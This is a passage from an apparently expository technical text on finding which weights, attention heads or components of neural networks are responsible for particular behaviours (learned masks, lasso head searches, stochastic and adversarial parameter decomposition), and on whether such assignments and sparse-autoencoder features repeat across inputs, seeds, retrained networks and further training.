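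They attribute this to redundancy, but deleting either of the two sets of rows stops the model from complying, as if compliance needed both. If the sets were redundant in the way *h1* and *h2* are, where one unit carries on when the other is gone, the model would still comply after one set was deleted. An engineer who found only LRP's rows could make a working edit, but would miss most of the rows that integrated gradients found, which could be used to make the same change.

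## Finding responsible weights by optimisation

An attribution score rates each unit or weight separately, so it can miss weights that matter only together. Researchers can instead specify what a set of weights should do, such as keep the network able to recognise ski resorts when all other weights are off, and use an optimiser to search for a set that does it.

### Learned masks

The simplest search learns a mask, a list of on/off values for the weights or units. Even 300 weights have more possible masks than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can try them all. Gradient descent can search efficiently, but only over values that change smoothly. The usual trick is to replace each on/off value with a number *m<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, computed from a trainable score *s<sub>i</sub>*. The original weights *W* stay frozen while training adjusts the scores to minimise

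$$\text{loss}_{\text{keep}} = E(m \odot W) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}$$

Here *E* is the network's error on the chosen class when each weight is multiplied by its *m<sub>i</sub>*, and λ sets the price of keeping a weight. A threshold then turns the numbers back into on and off. The result is a candidate for a sufficient set. To look for a necessary set, *m* marks the weights to remove:

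$$\text{loss}_{\text{destroy}} = -E((1-m) \odot W) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

A further term can keep the error on other classes low, so that the set is also specific.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used learned weight masks to find the parts of a network responsible for particular functions, and found that common architectures fail to reuse their submodules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) trained masks for single digits to see which of a network's two halves handled each one. It fixed the size of the mask instead of penalising it, so that only the top-scoring *q*% of weights were used.

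Several masks can satisfy the same objective equally well. In the three-unit network described earlier, the answer is A whenever *h1* + *h2* exceeds 0.8. With one mask value per unit, logit A on class A is *m<sub>1</sub>* + *m<sub>2</sub>*. Suppose training ends with a total of 0.9. The values (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) give the same logit and the same penalty, so which one training reaches depends only on the random starting scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the first mask keeps *h1* and the second keeps *h2*. The third keeps neither, so the network stops recognising A. A search for weights to destroy would have to mark both units, because either one is enough to recognise A, so the two objectives return sets of different sizes from the same network.

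A successful mask is also weak evidence that the network's original training put the function in the selected weights, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training. Optimising a mask can produce a well-performing subnetwork even from random weights. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* controlled for this and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks. Any study that relies on masks needs the same control.

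### Recovering attention heads from random removals

An attention block has parallel heads, each with its own weights for choosing which tokens to read and what to copy from them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the heads that a model needs for a capability such as mathematics. One way to find five such heads is to test the model with each head removed in turn, leave out the one whose removal hurts performance most, and repeat with the rest until five are gone. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this takes about 5,100 tests.

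Their method removes a random group of heads in each test and works out afterwards which heads were to blame. Let Φ<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if test *i* removed head *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *y<sub>i</sub>* be the accuracy in that test. A form of regression called the lasso then estimates the effect *x<sub>j</sub>* of each head:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

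*M* is the number of tests and β<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy with no heads removed. The penalty pushes most effects to exactly zero, and the method identifies the heads with the most negative effects as responsible. If only *k* of *N* heads matter and their effects are additive, the number of tests needed grows as *k* log(*N*/*k*). For 5 heads out of 1,024, that is about 27 times a constant.

When heads can compensate for each other, their effects are not additive, but the method can still detect them. Suppose accuracy falls from 1 to 0 only if two particular heads are both removed, and each test removes each head independently with probability *p*. Removing either head alone has no effect. Without the penalty, the regression would still give each of the two heads an effect of −*p*, because the other head is also removed in a fraction *p* of the tests. The regression therefore detects both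 heads, but the size of the estimated effect depends on how many heads each test removes on average.

The method came close to the exhaustive searches on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Search for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Tests | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on general tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, repeated five times | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| One at a time, once | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
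| Regression, purely random groups | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Regression, each head removed about equally often | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The last row somewhat overstates the method's typical effect, since the average change over three random seeds was −40.6 points. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion weights, removing the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 23 to 61 points and general performance by at most 1.3 points. Losses on code were less consistent, ranging from 7 to 49 points. Removing heads found with GSM8K also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points.

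Two heads accounted for most of the damage to mathematical performance, 35 points on GSM8K. Earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which independently supports linking them to mathematics. The rest of the list is less reliable. With 100 tests, the regression recovered only a third of the top five heads found by removing heads one at a time.

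The side effects are small partly because Bair and colleagues filtered out "universal" heads, such as one in Llama's second layer whose removal lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics and 38 on general tasks. The remaining heads are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept only these heads performed poorly.

Researchers can also mislabel heads that a search has correctly identified. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced performance to chance on both WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MMLU, a general knowledge test with a similar multiple-choice format. The head apparently handles questions in this format, but anyone who had tested only WMDP might have concluded that it stored hazardous knowledge.

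### Weights as a sum of components

Masks and head searches can only choose among parts that the architecture supplies. When features overlap in superposition, no choice of units or single weights may separate them. Parameter decomposition learns the parts as well, by writing each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number in *u<sub>c</sub>* times the *j*th number in *v<sub>c</sub>*. For a given input, the matrix outputs *u<sub>c</sub>* multiplied by how far the input points in the direction *v<sub>c</sub>*. A single weight row is the special case where *u<sub>c</sub>* has only one nonzero number.

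A matrix with two components shows what this adds:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the network only ever receives two inputs, (1, 1) for snow and (1, −1) for sand.

| Input | From component 1 | From component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
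| Sand (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

Each input uses one component, so component 1 could reasonably get the label "snow". No mask on the original matrix could separate the inputs this way, because each input needs both of the matrix's nonzero weights.

The same matrix can also be split into its two rows, and if the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each would need only one row. The weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right. The method selects the one that needs the fewest components per input, so the result depends on the data.

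To count the components an input needs, a second network predicts an importance *g<sub>c</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Training then multiplies each component by a number *m<sub>c</sub>* between *g<sub>c</sub>* and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. In the example, snow gives *g* = (1, 0). The first component must stay fully on, while the second can take any strength between 0 and 1 because it always contributes (0, 0).

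The unimportant components must be removable in any combination, which is a much stricter requirement than being removable all at once. Suppose two more components are added to the example, (1, 0)(1, 1)<sup>⊤</sup> and its negative. The sum is still *W*, and removing both changes nothing. But removing only the negative one changes the output for snow from (2, 2) to (4, 2). Both would therefore count as important, and a penalty on importance favours the decomposition without them. The rule also excludes lookup tables, in which every training example has its own invented component that reproduces the right output.

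It doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, though. In the earlier example *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a<sub>1</sub>* − *a<sub>2</sub>*), when both activations are 1, keeping unit 1 on holds the output at 1 whatever the strength of unit 2. A decomposition can therefore mark unit 1 as important and unit 2 as removable, or the reverse. Deleting only the unit marked important would leave the behaviour intact, because the other unit is enough to produce it.

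### Three versions of the method

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which components contribute most to the network's output for each input, keeps the top *k* and trains them to reproduce that output. Apollo Research (2025) tested it on three toy networks whose workings were known. One stored features in superposition, one performed more computations than it had neurons, and the last spread such computations over two layers. The method largely recovered the individual mechanisms.

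Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three weaknesses in this version:

- Each component was as large as the whole network. For a network with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would need 280 billion numbers.
- The user had to choose *k* in advance, and the method worked only in a narrow range of settings.
- Gradient attributions are often poor estimates of what removal would do, as with two units that can replace each other.

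The stochastic version uses far smaller components, each a rank-one part of a single matrix. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has 2.4 million weights, but one component of it needs only 3,840 numbers. Small networks predict the importances, so nobody has to choose *k*. Random removals replace the attributions, with *m<sub>c</sub>* set to a random value between *g<sub>c</sub>* and 1 in each training step. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

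The small networks received only one component's activity at one token, so they couldn't use context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) added an attention step that lets the same word have different importance at different positions. The method was tested on a two-layer network that had learned to find an earlier copy of a token and repeat what followed it. Five of the six matrices examined needed one component each. The sixth, which carried the identity of the token to be repeated, needed 11, probably because one direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens.

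Random removals turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant components each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. If each component is scaled by a random strength between 0 and 1, their effects mostly cancel out, and the typical error is about 0.3. Removing only those that push the logit up would lower it by 50. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that decompositions trained with random removals alone were vulnerable to such selective removals, which made the reconstruction worse than chance.

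The adversarial version uses gradients to search for the most harmful combination of removals, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. A perfect search would be too strict, because it could exploit tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice. In evaluation, the search must therefore use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, which favours systematic faults over accidents of a single text.

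The version also repairs components that combine two unrelated functions. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is the number of token positions at which a component is important, the new penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

The penalty is 9,967 for one component that is important at 1,000 positions, and 8,969 in total for two that are important at 500 positions each. Splitting therefore slightly lowers the penalty. Without this term, the penalty on importance would be the same in both cases.

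Training minimises five quantities: the error under adversarial removals, the error under random removals, the total importance, this frequency penalty, and the size of the leftover Δ. The leftover is the original matrix minus the sum of its components. Its importance is always 0, so the model must also work without it.

### The cost of decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 components across its 24 matrices, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 components were important at each token.

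Keeping only the important components makes the model noticeably worse. The table shows its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, and the share of the original training compute that was enough to reach the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each component at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
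| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model and the model with only the important components differ by 0.23. The original model used 88% of its training compute to gain that difference, so the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned late in training.

It also withstands only a limited search for harmful removals. The damage, measured by the KL divergence (0 when two models predict identical probabilities), was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" components does more damage by this measure than replacing the model's predictions with uniform guesses. It remains unclear how much resistance is enough, since nobody would deliberately choose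 such a combination when editing the model.

One case study looked for the components that predict a closing angle bracket in a short formula, and the result depended heavily on how the other components were removed. When all the others were removed completely, as an ordinary mask does, 14 components were enough. The same 14 failed completely when an adversary chose which other components to leave on. For a similar prediction earlier in the formula, a search with adversarial removals returned 162 components. Small circuits found with masks may therefore depend on all other components being off.

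The components can still be useful for editing. The researchers chose one that was active at the start of emoticons, such as on a colon, and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. This worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples balanced the intended change and side effects better. The researchers had chosen the task because the model had components dedicated to emoticons, so the result doesn't show that most behaviours are as easy to edit.

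### Decomposing only what a dataset uses

Someone studying one ability may not need all 9,972 components and can run the method only on relevant texts, as Christensen and Smith did with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They used two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active components. Suppressing the directions of one or two of them made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on the other examples they tested.

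However, two sentences leave most of each component undetermined. Their activations cover only a few directions, and what a component does in the others doesn't affect the training loss. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, solve this by training on two streams of text. On the target texts, the components must reproduce the output even when the adversary removes the leftover. On ordinary texts, the leftover is always on and handles everything the target texts don't use. Training still penalises components for being important on ordinary texts, which discourages interference there.

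On a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, a search for three of them found exactly those three, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. The researchers then targeted CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer language model. This search used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 components. With only these components, the model's predictions on CSS differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language tested. The set is therefore roughly sufficient for CSS but not specific to it. Many of its components also serve other texts, so deleting all 1,638 would damage the model's predictions on those texts too. Some individual components were much more specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

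In a larger model, with 85 million weights outside the embeddings, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", where the model has to predict "np" and "pd". They found 248 components. Removing those specific to one line erased its completion but hardly changed predictions on general text (divergence below 0.01). When they decomposed the two lines alone, removing the resulting components had heavy side effects, which supports using the second stream.

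They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is stronger evidence than deletion because training had never optimised for swaps. But short, memorised phrases are an easy test case. Redundancy is also a particular concern here, since any backup the target texts don't need can end up hidden in the leftover.

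### Tying components to activations

The adversarial method learns mainly from the model's final output, which gives little guidance about a matrix many layers below it. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, train each matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's own output. An encoder turns the model's activations at each token into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The list has two uses: a decoder rebuilds the activations from it, and each nonzero number switches on one weight component. Training minimises

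$$\Big\lVert Wx - \sum_{c\ \text{on}} u_c v_c^\top x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert r - d(z) \rVert^2$$

where *x* is the matrix's input, *r* the activations used by the encoder, *z* the list and *d* the decoder. Each component therefore belongs to one activation feature by construction.

Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on single matrices from three pretrained models. They removed selected components from the weights and divided the change in a chosen activation feature by the change in all other features. They compared this ratio with the ratio from removing the same number of random components.

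| Model | Activation-grounded, relative to random | Adversarial, relative to random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 0.9 |

A value of 1 means that the selected components were no better than random ones, so the adversarial method failed this test on all three models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method, which was designed to decompose all of a model's matrices together. The activation-grounded edits were also far from precise. For Qwen, the ratio before comparison with random components was only 0.053, so most of the change was still in other features.

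They then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each, or 442,368 in total. Storing these takes about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the matrices contain. To test some of the components, they used a well-studied task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". One attention head normally attends to the repeated name, which helps later heads avoid it. Subtracting one pair of components from that head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, substantially weakened its attention to the repeated name.

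This direct removal shows that the pair helps produce the attention pattern, but not whether the model then chooses the wrong name. The method also doesn't guarantee that such removals are safe in general, because it drops the requirements that the components sum to the original weights and that unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. Subtracting *u<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub><sup>⊤</sup>* from a matrix changes its output whenever the input has any part along *v<sub>c</sub>*, even when the encoder would have left the component off.

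### Penalties, component counts and uniqueness

Bushnaq and colleagues report that the strength of the importance penalty is one of the most sensitive settings in a decomposition. Too high a penalty makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the model poorly, while too low a penalty leaves too many components active at once. If the frequency penalty is too low, components tend to combine unrelated functions. In a toy network, researchers can check the settings against the known mechanisms. In a language model, they have to judge by reconstruction error and the number of active components, which trade off against each other.

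The number of available components matters less. With between half and four times its usual number available, the adversarial method always used about 6,500 to 7,000, counting components active at least once per million tokens. Two competing methods that decompose activations used more components whenever more were available. This suggests that the adversarial method doesn't split mechanisms just because it has spare components, although it may not find the same components each time.

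Nobody has shown that a language model has a single correct decomposition. Running the adversarial method with different random seeds produces decompositions that only partly match, and Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a space of equally faithful decompositions. Activation features narrow the choice, but they are defined by a learned encoder, and training could have produced different ones.

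It is also unclear whether these methods scale to large models. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance for the four-layer model has more than 500 million weights, compared with the 28 million being explained. The activation-grounded method has been applied to only one matrix of a model with 8 billion weights.

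## Whether the same assignment comes out twice

Decompositions from different random seeds only partly match, and most other localisation methods also depend on choices unrelated to the network, such as which texts the researcher scored. Before deleting any weights, an engineer should know whether another reasonable choice would have produced a different list.

Repeating an assignment can mean four things, and an assignment can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

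| What changes | What stays the same | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs used for scoring | The network and the method | Rank correlation, top-*k* overlap |
| The random seed of the analysis tool | The network and the inputs | One-to-one matching of directions |
| The network, trained again from a new seed | Architecture and training data | Best correlation between units' activations |
| The network's weights, through further training | The numbering of the units | Change in each connection's effect |

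### How to measure agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of the same *n* units. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between unit *i*'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest units that two rankings have in common. If two rankings of five units are identical except that the third and fifth units are swapped, their rank correlation is 0.6 but their top-2 overlap is 100%. The difference matters in large layers, where most units score near zero and noise largely determines their order. For two random rankings of 10,000 units, the expected top-100 overlap is 1%.

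Both measures need unit 150 to be the same unit in both rankings. That holds when only the inputs change, but a retrained tool or network can list its units in any order, because of permutation symmetry. Researchers then have to pair the units first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing π that maximises the total similarity *s*:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i s(i, \pi(i))$$

Studies usually measure the similarity between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, and most count a pair as a match if it is above 0.7. This is a loose definition of "the same", since two directions 45 degrees apart would match, although random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

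### The same network on other inputs

Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in a loop when they write long lists. One of them, asked for the 88 constellations, got most of the first 47 right and then answered "Volans" for the rest. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible by computing gradient times activation on a recorded looping answer.

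The neuron rankings barely repeated between recordings of the same prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.056 in the E4B model and 0.122 in the larger 31B model. The top-100 overlap was also low, at 0.097 and 0.205, so the disagreement was not limited to unimportant neurons. Removing whole layers gave no more consistent results. Over six recordings per model, the layer whose removal had the strongest effect was never the one the researchers had originally selected.

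Yet some of the edits worked. The researchers zeroed the outgoing weights of three neurons in E4B and 1,062 in 31B. On new prompts and random seeds, the four edited models looped in 12 of 384 answers, down from 46 before editing. For comparison, the researchers also made five random edits per model, matched to the selected edits in layer, size and type of change. The selected edits clearly reduced looping more than the random ones in E4B, and in 31B when the model reasoned before answering, but not in the 26B model, where the selected edit disabled three experts (alternative MLP blocks that the model selects from at each token).

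An unreliable ranking could still lead to edits that worked because Lazaridis and colleagues used it only to propose candidates. They tried the candidates on complete answers and kept those that reduced looping, so the evidence for the three neurons comes from these trials and the held-out test. The ranking alone would not have reliably identified "the looping neurons", because the top 100 mostly changed from one recording to the next.

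Averaging over more inputs should help. If recordings differ only by independent noise and two of them correlate at *r*, then two averages of *n* recordings each correlate at

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

To reach 0.9, E4B would need about 150 recordings per average and 31B about 65. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for scores, not their ranks. They help explain why the rankings repeated so much better in the audit by Eswar and colleagues, which averaged over many texts.

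### The same network with a retrained tool

A sparse autoencoder expresses activations as combinations of a few features and represents each feature as a direction. Researchers call its full list of features a dictionary.

Training the autoencoder again from another random seed gives a partly different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B had a counterpart across seeds. Much better agreement was reported in later studies of smaller dictionaries, including *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026).

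| Study | Activations from | Dictionary size | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B, averaged over sentences | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
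| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Each feature has a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder direction, which determines when it is active. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature only if both directions matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7, while Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of features with any partner above 0.7, and the share that meets the stricter two-sided rule.

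Size still matters within a single study. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which activations really are sums of a fixed set of features, some far more common than others. A small dictionary has room only for the most common ones. They prove that a near-optimal dictionary of size *m* recovers feature *i*, under certain conditions, if its frequency *p<sub>i</sub>* is large enough compared with the total frequency of the features that don't fit:

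$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here *C* is a constant and the features are numbered from most to least common. If the frequency of feature *j* is proportional to 1/*j*², the sum is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, so the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √*m*. Making the dictionary four times as large therefore doubles the number of features covered but halves their share of the dictionary.

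The measured results follow the same pattern, although far more features match than the theorem guarantees. The three Gemini dictionaries had 470, 3,564 and 17,856 matched features. The largest dictionary had the most, but it also had many features that depended on the seed. Its lower percentage of matches may be partly due to its using 64 features per input instead of 32, since Paulo and Belrose found that using more features at once also reduces agreement.

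### Stable features and stable subspaces

A percentage for the whole dictionary doesn't show which features a researcher can trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the unstable group only to about 8%.

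The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

A feature with a convincing label may still not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label predicted the feature's activity well, but the feature's closest match in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining the autoencoder is therefore a useful check even on features that look meaningful.

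Researchers can also get more repeatable features by accepting lower accuracy. In the same layer, 81% of the features were stable with an older type of autoencoder, which penalises total activity instead of fixing the number of active features. But that type accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the standard type.

Some of the instability may come from searching for single directions. Two perpendicular arrows pointing north and east span the same plane as two pointing northeast and northwest. If a network uses the whole plane, one run of the tool may return the first pair and another run the second. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of two dictionaries occupied largely the same subspace, though the individual directions differed.

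They then tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This result makes the explanation plausible for GPT-2 but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable feature there. An assignment to a whole subspace may therefore repeat even when an assignment to a single direction doesn't, but it's less useful for editing because removing the subspace removes every feature in it.

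### Matched features that do different things

Two features can point the same way and still be active on different inputs, in which case removing them has different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

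$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25, which is the error when the match changes the output in the same direction but only half as much.

| Model and layer | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 79% | 70% |

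Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but in DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed. Counting similar directions therefore overstates how many edits would carry over to another dictionary. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners, so chance doesn't explain the successes.

Li could predict most results without running the later layers, by comparing what the two features added to the activations at that layer. In one case this failed even on new images. The contributions were similar enough to pass at that layer (error 0.18), but the error at the output was 0.45.

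### Separately trained networks

Training the whole network again is a much harder test. The new network's activations have their own coordinates, so comparing directions between the two networks is meaningless. Researchers can instead check whether a neuron in one network is active on the same inputs as a neuron in the other.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each other copy, using 100 million tokens of text. With thousands of candidates, the best correlation will be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of each layer:

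$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Big)$$

Here *M* is the set of other copies, ρ is the correlation with a real neuron, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a rotated one. They called a neuron universal if this difference exceeded 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small. Universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma.

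Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small model through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The choice of cutoff changed the share more than this additional training did. At 300,000 steps, the share was 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cutoff of 0.6.

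Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the other neurons changed them very little. The second result is surprising because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total, and it needs confirmation before anyone concludes that the model hardly uses them.

When a neuron has no counterpart in another network, that network may still represent the same feature across several neurons, which comparing neurons one by one would miss. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but spanned them with different directions. Changing only the autoencoder's seed had a similar effect, though here the networks themselves differed.

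Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show how this can happen in a linear autoencoder, a network with no activation function. If its first matrix is *W* and its second is *V*, then for any invertible matrix *A*

$$VWx = (VA^{-1})(AWx)$$

Two networks can produce identical outputs even though their hidden units respond to completely different combinations of inputs. Some researchers argue that studies disagree about how much models share partly because some studies use stricter criteria than others. For example, the same pairs of inputs may be the most similar in two models, but how similar they are may differ.

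An elementwise activation function rules out most such changes of coordinates, as Godfrey and colleagues showed for ReLU. The GPT-2 neurons have an elementwise activation function, yet only a few per cent of them recur across separately trained networks. Networks can therefore assign features to units differently even when the activation function distinguishes those units from other directions in the layer.

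Autoencoder features may recur more often than neurons. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 features from two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. About 27,000 features (21%) had a counterpart in the other model whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.5 or more, and about 11,000 (8%) had one at 0.7 or more. These figures don't subtract a chance level, so they aren't directly comparable with those for neurons. However, the two models differed in far more than their random seed, which may have reduced the number of matches.

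### The same network after further training

A unit keeps its index during further training, but its function may change. This matters to engineers who locate the weights behind an ability and then train only those, hoping to leave everything else intact.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how strongly each connection between weight matrices affected the output, by replacing the signal it carried with one from another input. Summing the changes in these effects gives a distance between the network before and after training:

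$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i,j} \big|\,I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}}\,\big|$$

The important connections moved considerably, even for tasks the model could already do well. They moved more in attention blocks than in MLP blocks.

The researchers then located 800 weight matrices for a task in Mistral-7B and trained only those on the task, freezing the rest. For comparison, they also trained all the weights and, separately, 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same proportions from attention and MLP blocks. On arithmetic, training only the located matrices gave better results than training all the weights, but not substantially better results than training the randomly chosen ones. The benefit apparently came from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

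One explanation is that the search found the matrices the model was already using, but training would have used others, which were frozen. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained the whole model first, located the important matrices in the result, and restarted from the original model with only these unfrozen. Accuracy improved substantially on both arithmetic and the general task they wanted to preserve. The method is impractical because it requires training the whole model first, but the result supports the view that the original locations were out of date.

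They expected location to work better for factual knowledge, which depends more on MLP blocks. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, its error rate on that material was 73.6% with located matrices and 71.6% with random ones. For induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. Location had a larger advantage for biology, as predicted, but only of two percentage points.

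### Whether an unstable answer is a wrong one

Two runs can return results that don't overlap at all but are both correct. In the three-unit network described earlier, one search may return *h1* and another *h2*, and either unit is sufficient for class A. *PhysSAE* (2026) similarly argues that, for networks that solve physical equations, infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well with the same number of active features. The paper therefore interprets low agreement between seeds as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions.

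But low agreement alone can't show that they are equally valid. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data in which the true features were known, and the unstable features mostly didn't match them. The autoencoders had found the right plane but the wrong directions within it, so removing one of those directions would have affected a mixture of the true features.

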